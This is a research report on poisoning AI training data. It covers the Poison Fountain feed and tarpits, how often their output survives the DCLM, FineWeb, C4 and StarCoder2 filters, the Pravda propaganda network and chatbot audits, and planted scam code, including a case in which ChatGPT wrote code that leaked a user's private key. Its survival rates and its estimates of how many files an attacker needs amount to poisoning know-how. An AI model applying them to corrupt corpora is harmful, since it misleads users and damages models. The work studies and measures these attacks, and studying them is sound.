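The makers of Poison Fountain want to damage the models themselves. On their website, they call machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and ask site owners to pass the project's feed of faulty data to AI crawlers. Landymore reported on 12 January 2026 that the project had launched the week before (*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*), although Zhang, Jiang and colleagues date the tool to December 2025. An unnamed member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies, but that member is the only source for the claim.

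SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be effective.

The feed produces a new document for every request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of them in August 2026, and three annotators checked a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic and misused or invented programming functions. They found at least one such defect in 219 documents (68 percent), and in 70 percent of the sample's 158 text documents. One fluent report of a baseball game, for example, named a team that does not exist. The annotators agreed closely, so the defect rate is probably reliable for that month's output. But the developer changes the generator often, and announced 11 new versions between February and June.

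Few people seem to be involved in Poison Fountain. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in the tool's own Reddit community. Across 25 communities, the researchers found 45 threads about the tool, and in 12 of them someone claimed to have deployed it. These figures exclude website owners who use it without mentioning it on Reddit.

### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues identified eight public sites that Reddit users had described as serving generated content, then searched for them in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. The crawls contained 564 distinct documents generated by three of the sites: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built and 14 from the Poison Fountain feed.

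The tools' own developers run all three sites. Only one Poison Fountain site on the list is run by someone else, and it did not appear in the archive. Developers' sites may attract more links than an ordinary adopter's, and Common Crawl favours well-linked domains. Even on a developer's site, an endless maze yielded only about 85 captures a month, probably because the crawler takes a limited sample from each domain.

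The count of 564 excludes another 4,353 distinct documents of generated output in Common Crawl, which come from two sites that Iocaine's developer runs. The researchers left them out because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites. These documents would add little to most corpora, since Iocaine's pages contain hardly any prose. The extraction tool used for FineWeb extracted no main text from 1,999 of 2,000 sample pages.

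To see whether tarpit text had entered a finished corpus, the researchers looked for it in FineWeb, which by then extended to June 2025. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in that period, across four crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, which held 36 of the captures, and found one page from the maze. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. The page is nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. Poison Fountain did not yet exist, so the search could not test whether its output would pass FineWeb's filters.

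### Why filters kept false text

Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt three text pipelines from their published descriptions and ran the tools' output through them, along with ordinary pages from the 2026 crawls and genuine technical documentation, which most Poison Fountain text imitates. The share that survived each pipeline was:

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
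| Nepenthes pages found in Common Crawl | 5.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary crawled pages, all languages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary crawled pages in English | Not given | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filtering less than half as often as ordinary English web pages, and C4's about as often. It survived more often than the crawled pages overall only because both pipelines discard non-English text, and just 28 percent of those pages were in English. The rebuilt DCLM pipeline rejected almost everything, including nearly 99 percent of a sample from FineWeb, so the 0.1 percent survival rate of Poison Fountain's text is not evidence that the pipeline detected the errors.

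None of the pipelines checks whether a statement is true, and a false sentence can have the same form as a true one. A single rule about the characters in a text accounted for 97 percent of the removals of Poison Fountain documents, and it rejected genuine documentation even more often. FineWeb kept 27 of the text documents that the annotators had checked, and 23 of those (85 percent) were defective, compared with 70 percent before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering increased the share of defective documents, but there is no sign that it reduced it.

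Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better. Used on its own, DCLM's classifier passed 43 percent of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11 percent of real English pages. The text was also more predictable than FineWeb's, so a filter that rejects surprising text would be more likely to keep it. Poison Fountain's code passed a public code pipeline almost as often as real code did.

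Nepenthes' babble fails the filters more often because some of its faults are visible in the form of the text. But 69 percent of the babble from the blogger's tarpit passed FineWeb's pipeline, and 64 percent passed C4's. At the measured rates, about 50 of the 564 archived documents would get through FineWeb's pipeline and about 65 through C4's. Only four of the archived Poison Fountain documents were text, so the expected number from that group to get through is between zero and two.

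A developer could ask a language model to look for errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the annotators. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the annotators scored 0.92 among themselves. Some models flagged close to the right number of documents but picked the wrong ones. The models were worst at errors that can only be found by reading the whole document. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the six and might do better, but checking billions of documents would be expensive.

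Blocking known sources takes less work. Leaving out three sites would have removed all 564 documents, and the researchers suggest watching the communities where developers announce such sites. This approach would miss an owner who serves the feed from an ordinary domain and tells no one. Searching a corpus for known false statements would not find the feed's output either, because each confirmed error appeared only once in the 2,000 documents.

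### Whether this output could damage a model

Nobody has trained a model on the output of these tools. The 564 documents exceed the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but every document in that experiment paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next, and a tarpit's babble has no consistent message. Training on either would, at most, make a model slightly less accurate in general.

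General damage probably takes much more text. At the lowest rate that did harm in the experiment with false medical advice, poisoning a corpus the size of FineWeb would take about 150,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the amount needed does not grow with the corpus, about 1,000 documents would be enough, but they would still have to focus on one subject, as the vaccine articles did.

Common Crawl may also poorly represent what the large labs have collected, since commercial crawlers appear to visit the mazes heavily, judging by Aaron B's logs. The labs' corpora could contain far more of this text than the public ones do, or none if the labs' filters remove it.

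### Protest and harm to bystanders

Three researchers at Monash University defend data poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience in an article republished by Stuff as *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026). They place it in a tradition of sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls. They argue that philosophers have long accepted that people may break the law to resist serious injustice that the law allows. If AI companies damage privacy, copyright and secure work with state approval, they say, poisoning the companies' data may be justified even where it is illegal. They consider its legal status unclear but say US or British computer-misuse laws may apply.

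They also concede that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may mislead its users instead of driving them away. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the large companies filter their data, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Those systems may therefore be easier to damage than the chatbots the protesters want to corrupt.

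False text meant to mislead AI models can also reach ordinary search users, as it did in June 2026 through live search instead of training. An AI-generated answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from J.D. Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the answer partly to the AI mixing up its sources and partly to activists on Reddit. The activists, whose complaint was against AI companies, had been spreading a story about Vance's death to mislead AI models.

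In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) replies directly to the Monash authors and doubts that such methods amount to resistance. The quality of AI tools threatens creative workers, and attacks on individual users or systems don't reduce it. Wilkowski argues that a successful attack would have to make AI useless in at least some of its most critical applications. If so, the attacks that work as protest would also put the most bystanders at risk.

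Poison Fountain also fits awkwardly with the idea of civil disobedience held by John Rawls, the philosopher whom the Monash authors cite. Rawls had in mind public acts that appeal to fellow citizens to change a law or policy, but the Poison Fountain member who spoke to The Register had given up on regulation, saying, "What's left is weapons." An artist or site owner who wants payment or consent comes closer to Rawls's idea, because a company could meet that demand.

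Tarpits are easier to justify, because an owner may want to protect a server whether or not any model trains on the garbage. But they can also trap useful crawlers, and Nepenthes catches almost any crawler that enters. In a June 2026 post under Techdirt's *scraping* tag, Tori Noble points out that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive all depend on automated copying, but accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline. Iocaine sorts visitors first, which should spare more of the useful crawlers if the owner can tell them from disguised bots.

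### Estimates for this route

The entries for cost, labour and delay are rough judgements for a planter who already runs a website. The survival rates apply to documents that a crawler has captured.

| | Tarpit | Poison Fountain text |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Almost nothing beyond the site's normal running costs | Almost nothing, since the developer supplies the text |
| Labour | Hours to set up | Hours to set up |
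| Chance of inclusion | 3–6% per archived Nepenthes page and 0–4% per Iocaine page; much higher for one home-made tarpit | 0.1–51% per archived document, depending on the pipeline; the chance of capture is unknown |
| Delay | Several months to years | Several months to years |
| Quality of evidence | Good on public crawls and filters; one page confirmed in a released corpus; no model trained on the output | Good on defects and filters; only 14 archived documents, all from the developer's own feed; no model trained on the output |

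## Propaganda sites and whether models learned from them

Governments and their supporters can also publish so much on their own websites that crawlers and search engines keep finding it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages. Chatbots sometimes cite these sites, so the network reaches users through live search. But most audits of its influence did not test whether any model had learned from the sites in training.

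### A network with few readers

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of hundreds of sites and has targeted more than eighty countries and regions, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The sites publish no original content and rely heavily on machine translation. They copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT* reports that the French agency Viginum identified the network's administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

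Estimates of the network's output differ. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, put it at at least 3 million articles a year. Pulse-Z cites figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 (2.2 million a year) and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Because the sites copy and translate articles, the number of distinct stories must be much smaller.

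Few people read the Pravda network's sites. The analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The project concluded that the network was probably meant for language models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". DFRLab later found that the main English-language site gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easier to collect.

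This evidence is circumstantial. Most sites that want search traffic publish a sitemap, and many sites repeating the same story can also influence people, because the sites seem to confirm one another.

The research group CheckFirst also found links to the network on X and in Wikipedia articles. A Wikipedia link can bring readers to a site that would otherwise have few. It could also help the site's pages pass a quality filter like Meta's, which favoured pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites.

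### What NewsGuard's audits measured

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of cases. In its headline about the result, Meduza (2025) wrote that the network had "flooded training data", but NewsGuard measured only the chatbots' answers.

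*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full list of questions or its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. It also criticises the audit for not separating answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false news stories in general. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that refusals fell from 31 percent of questions to none over the same period. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the rate of false claims therefore rose much less, from about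 26 to 35 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers also gave the chatbots web access during that year, so live search could explain part of the rise.

In January 2026 the rate was just over 28 percent across 11 chatbots tested on 10 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In August 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR put 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines, a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The results were more reassuring. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

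### Why other audits found different rates

In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced a Pravda link. The links appeared when a question closely matched a story that mainstream media had not covered.

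Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They treat this as an alternative to deliberate grooming, but both explanations could be true. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source for some obscure claims, whether or not its operators planned it. The researchers argue, however, that an operation trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies everything.

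The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only such topics. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of them. Many of those answers included a warning or named the source. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 percent.

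In the largest audit, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models a much broader set of 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

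How often AI assistants cite sources tied to hostile states may depend more on language than on the Pravda network. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. Pravda sites made up only 1 percent of those citations. Most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions, and these were most common on well-documented topics. Data voids may therefore explain why chatbots cite Pravda, but they don't explain most citations of Russian state sources.

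The audits measured different things, so their rates are not directly comparable:

| Date of audit or report | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the story | 33% |
| April 2025 | Known and obscure Kremlin claims | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| August 2025 | False news stories in general | Answers that repeated the story | 35% |
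| October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| November 2026 | Latvian election, in Russian | Answers citing a hostile state's sources | 34.6% |
| December 2026 | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Answers that agreed with the narrative | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro's result probably best reflects what an ordinary user would see, because they did not limit their questions to the hardest cases. GDI's result better reflects what happens when someone asks about a story that only propagandists have covered.

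### Telling training from live search

Switching off a chatbot's search is the most direct test of whether its model learned a story in training. But a chatbot that still repeats the story may have guessed, especially if the question contains the claim. Researchers can check for guessing by also asking about similar claims that nobody has published.

None of these audits appears to have compared answers with search on and off. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces and found that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never linked to a Pravda site. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether Gemini learned the claims in training, guessed, or read a page without citing it.

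Another test, also with search off, compares models whose training data ends before a story first appeared with models whose training data ends after. The August 2026 test used stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The most recent were probably too new to be in the chatbots' training data, but the testers were comparing products rather than training dates.

Citations can show that a chatbot used live search, but a missing citation does not rule it out. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to work out its sources from the answers. Lists of known propaganda sites also missed most of the support for Russian propaganda in *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results that people labelled for such support. Much of the support they missed came from mainstream outlets.

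GDI also blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results, which cut the number of answers with those sites in their results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to tell whether other sites carried the same claims, or whether the model relied on its training or on the wording of the question.

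The remaining tests check for the text itself, either in an open training corpus or in what the model has memorized. Finding a page in a finished corpus proves that the page was available to a model trained on that corpus, but not that it changed any answers. The same tests apply to other planted content, such as scam addresses in code that models write.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked directly for evidence that models were trained on Pravda content. Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If those 40,000 pages passed FineWeb's filters as often as ordinary English pages did in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' test, about 13,000 would remain. Removing duplicates could cut that number sharply, because the network copies its articles from elsewhere.

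DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without assistant training, had memorised propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. The close match is strong evidence that Meta's training data included the article's text, though the copy could have come from a site other than RT.

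The same test failed for a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters kept the pages out of the training data. But models memorise only a small part of the text they are trained on, so the pages may have been included anyway.

DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a pro-China network of sites. The sites use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl saved empty pages, as it did with online advertisements. The network's press releases load without scripts, and the model nearly reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

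DFRLab could not run this test on Pravda because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data end. The report still states that propaganda has already compromised training data, and cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough. This claim is persuasive for the RT article but premature for Pravda, whose articles make many different claims instead of repeating one trigger and response.

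Pravda's content is known to reach models through live search, but it has not been shown to reach them through training. Searching FineWeb for the network's pages, as Zhang and colleagues did for tarpit pages, would show whether Pravda's pages had reached a finished corpus. A large open model with more recent training data would allow the memory test.

Some developers already filter out such sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose training data exclude sites that authorities in the EU have banned for propaganda. The developers still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian text in the remaining data. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed the roughly 5 percent that were about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This must also have removed accurate writing on those subjects.

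### An invented disease

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to trace how language models take in and repeat information.

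The preprints contained obvious clues that the disease was fake. The authors and their institutions were invented, and the funders were the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad", according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot still presented the disease as real, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

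An invented word is a good marker because nobody else has used it. A model with search off would be unlikely to guess that bixonimania affects the eyes, so a correct description would suggest that it learned the word in training. The test would work best on a model whose training data end after early 2024 but before April 2026, when the hoax became widely known. Later models may have learned about the disease from news stories instead.

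The experiment showed that the chatbots repeated the claim about bixonimania, but no published test appears to have established whether they learned it in training or found it by searching. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the server has since taken down both preprints.

### A false death in a search summary

DuckDuckGo's false report that Donald Trump had died is easier to explain. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one post gave the date of death as 7 June 2026 and that DuckDuckGo's summary repeated that date.

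Dellinger reported the false answer on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo relies on models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and none of these companies could have trained a model on the story and released it in that time. The summary also cited a fake local-news article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" its tool and corrected the answer.

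The timing and the citations show that the story came from live search, and there is no evidence that any model learned it in training. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, still calls the case data poisoning, a term that usually refers to training data.

The posts could still enter a future training set. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content "is clearly satire". A vote-based filter like the one in the first version of Dolma would not remove jokes that the group's members had upvoted.

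### Estimates for this route

The entries for cost, labour and delay are rough judgements. The delays apply to training, not to live search.

| | Large network of propaganda sites | A few pages about an invented topic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Unknown; hosting and domain names for hundreds of sites, plus machine translation | Almost nothing |
| Labour | Probably a small team, since software does most of the copying and translating | Days |
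| Chance of inclusion | Unknown; Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, before filtering | Unknown |
| Delay | Several months to years | Several months to years |
| Quality of evidence | Good on live search and on capture by Common Crawl; no finished corpus or model tested for Pravda text | Good that chatbots repeated the claims; live search shown for the Reddit story, neither route shown for bixonimania |

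## Public code repositories

Models learn to program partly from code that people publish, usually in repositories, which are project folders with a record of every change. Anyone with a free account can create a repository on GitHub, the largest host, without asking an editor or moderator. Planted code is therefore easy to put online, but it is harder to say how often an AI developer would collect it for training.

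### From GitHub to a training corpus

The best-documented large code corpus is The Stack v2, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the industry standard. BigCode, a collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built it to train its StarCoder2 models. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), BigCode started with the September 2023 edition of the archive kept by Software Heritage, a nonprofit that tries to preserve all published source code. It took the latest version of the main branch, the principal line of development, from every GitHub repository in the archive.

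They then sorted the files by licence. GitHub's records gave no licence for 97 percent of repositories, so the builders ran a program that searched the repositories for licence texts. They kept code with a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse, and code with no licence. They dropped code with a commercial licence or a copyleft licence, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Planted code can easily meet these conditions, because whoever publishes a repository chooses its licence.

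Simple rules removed automatically generated files and files with extremely long lines, too few letters or large blocks of encoded data. Fifteen volunteers also looked through about 1,000 file types and excluded 130. They were judging file types, so they had no reason to check whether a particular program worked.

The training data for the largest StarCoder2 model included 528 million of the 784 million files that remained in 32 popular programming languages after duplicate removal. It included about 99 percent of the Python files, but only 40 percent of the Java files and 6 percent of the HTML files. Java and JavaScript each ended up at almost exactly 200 gigabytes, which suggests that the builders capped the amount of data from each.

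BigCode also collected GitHub issues, the threads where users report bugs, so outsiders can add text to the dataset through projects they don't control. It removed very short threads and comments by bots, and treated a conversation between at least two users as a sign of quality.

Like LAION's image datasets, The Stack v2 is distributed as a list of pointers, but split-view poisoning does not work on it. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) explains that each pointer is a hash of the file's contents, so a changed file no longer matches. Old files also stay available. When the researchers fetched 52.1 million files from Software Heritage, only 84 were missing. So if GitHub removes a malicious repository after Software Heritage has copied it, corpus builders may still get it from the archive.

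Duplicate removal mostly compares whole files, which leaves a lot of repetition inside them. Pennino and colleagues compared the structure of functions and similar units of code, ignoring names and values. In Java, excluding the smallest units, 34 percent had a structure that occurred more than 100 times. In a sample of Python and JavaScript files, 73 percent of these repeated units were not exact copies, and most of those differed too much for the usual near-copy check to catch. Duplicate removal therefore does not reliably reduce a repeated planted function to one copy.

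Some newer corpora are more selective. Stack-Edu keeps the files from The Stack v2 that score well for educational value. It has about 130 million files in its ten largest languages, extrapolating from Pennino and colleagues' 40 percent sample, compared with 375 million in StarCoder2's training data. Nobody has reported how often planted code passes this filter. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a similar classifier for web pages gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's, so Stack-Edu's filter may not keep planted code out.

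A repository created today cannot enter the 2023 edition of The Stack v2 or any dataset selected from it. It can reach only models whose developers collect new code. The large labs presumably do this, since their models need to work with recent programming tools.

### Faulty code that passes the filters

Poison Fountain, the service that supplies false text for AI crawlers, also produces faulty code. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the StarCoder2 filters and ran 1,003 samples of this code through them. For comparison, they used 2,000 ordinary files from 104 GitHub repositories and 2,000 files from The Stack, the first version of BigCode's corpus.

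| Code | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Ordinary GitHub files | 95.0% |
| The Stack | 95.3% |

Three annotators checked 164 of the Poison Fountain samples and found defects in 109 (66.5 percent). Most of the defective samples contained broken logic, misuse of a real programming function, or both. In one example, the program tested whether a value was present and then did the opposite of what it should. Of the checked samples that passed the filters, 65.2 percent were defective, so filtering barely changed the rate.

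The filters check a file's form, and this code has few flaws of that kind. A parser, which checks whether code follows the grammar of its language, accepted 99.7 percent of it. The median sample was also longer, at 130 lines compared with 66 for files in The Stack.

At a survival rate of 93.6 percent, an outsider would need about 267 collected files for 250 to remain, on average. If only defective files count, the figure rises to about 410. These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of web comments that the same target would require, but they leave out a term. Zhang and colleagues assume that the code has already reached public repositories, and they did not measure how often a corpus builder would collect a new one. If that chance is c, the average number of files needed is

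250 / (0.936 × c)

With c at one in ten, this gives about 2,670 files, and with c at one in a hundred, about 26,700. But files in the same repository are usually collected together. If an outsider puts all 267 in one repository, probably either nearly all of them will enter the corpus or none will. Spreading the files over many repositories would make the number collected more predictable without raising the average.

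The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment all demonstrated the same behaviour. Poison Fountain's errors differ from file to file, so a model would be unlikely to learn any particular error from 250 of its files.

### Repositories built to promote a fake interface

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a campaign with a much more consistent message. It involved a fake programming interface (API) for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Programmers use an API to let their software call on another service, but this one diverted users' money to the attacker.

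The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. According to Netcraft, the accounts behind them had detailed profiles, social media pages and believable coding histories. The company found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI-assisted programming. Those copies are more worrying for a corpus builder than the originals, because they come from real people with genuine histories.

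Netcraft, a security company that sells detection and takedown services, says the attacker designed the accounts for AI training pipelines, but it gives no direct evidence of that motive. The same tutorials and repositories would attract programmers and appear in live search tools, and a thief could profit from either much sooner than from a future model.

At least one loss involved an AI model. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scam2Prompt* how a user asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy tokens on a Solana trading platform. The platform had no official interface for this, and the scam's documentation closely matched the request. ChatGPT wrote a program that sent the user's private key, which gives full control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to the fake service. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. ChatGPT's answer included the fake service's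 address, but the incident doesn't show which of the promotional pages the address came from, or whether any of them was in the training data.

Fake popularity could help such a campaign. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) assumes that attackers will inflate a repository's stars and forks, GitHub's counts of users who have bookmarked or copied it. The paper argues that this would make people more likely to adopt the code, but does not measure the effect. Fake stars do exist, and He, Yang and colleagues reported 4.5 million suspected ones in a 2024 study. Fake stars would have done little to get a repository into The Stack v2, because its builders started with every GitHub repository in the archive, regardless of popularity. They matter more where an AI developer favours popular projects, or where programmers use stars to decide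 what to copy.

### Scam addresses in models' code

Chen and colleagues tested whether the ChatGPT incident was isolated. They took two public lists of scam sites, found 28,570 pages that still loaded, and had language models write programming requests based on each page's content. They sent the resulting 265,114 requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which produced about 1.06 million programs. Three detection services checked the web addresses in those programs, and a program counted as malicious if any service flagged one of its addresses.

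All four models wrote malicious programs, at an average rate of 4.2 percent. This rate is weak evidence about everyday programming, because every request came from a scam page and used that page's vocabulary.

In all, 3,150 requests drew malicious code from all four models. Of these, 1,991 named a scam site's address or domain outright, so a model could simply have copied it from the request. The researchers took a sample of those and all of the others, then discarded any that reviewers did not consider ordinary programming requests. This left a benchmark of 1,377 requests, of which 1,035 named no scam address or domain. They gave it to seven models released in 2025:

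| Model | Malicious code, all requests | Malicious code, requests naming no scam address | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

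Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 requests that every model completed, it produced malicious code 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 25.6 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues warn that the benchmark is a stress test, because it consists of requests that had already led four models to produce malicious code. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

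The study is weaker evidence about where the addresses came from. Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated the training data. Training is a plausible source, because the tests excluded search and other outside tools and most of the benchmark requests did not supply an address. But a request without an address could still name the service, and a model can often guess a company's domain from its name.

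Models sometimes guess web addresses. When Netcraft asked models in the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands, they suggested 97 domains, of which 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. A model could also guess a scam service's real address by chance.

Chen and colleagues also report that all four original models had 2,029 scam domains in common. They infer that the companies' crawlers had independently collected the same scam content. However, the models had only 1,119 full addresses in common, even though one domain can have many addresses. Models that had memorised the same documentation should often produce the same full address, whereas models that guessed the domain from the service's name and made up the rest would mainly have the domain in common.

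The tests for propaganda stories would also work here. If a model produced the addresses of scam sites newer than its training data as often as those of older sites, the older addresses must be guesses too. Until someone runs such tests, it is reasonable to believe that some of the addresses came from training data, but nobody can say how many. They may not have come from code repositories, since ordinary web pages also advertise scam services.

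### What poisoned code has done to models

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on poisoning code models. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues made two code-completion models recommend insecure encryption, but the flaw was easy to notice because it appeared whenever a programmer used encryption. In 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues made the planted files harder to spot, and Yan and colleagues produced flawed suggestions that security tools missed.

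Zhang and colleagues tested their code filters on planted files from Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment. Depending on the version of the attack, the planted files passed the filters 0 to 3.3 percentage points less often than their clean counterparts. With only 60 pairs of files per version, the difference was at most two files. This result suggests that the filters miss code known to change a model as easily as they miss Poison Fountain's random faults.

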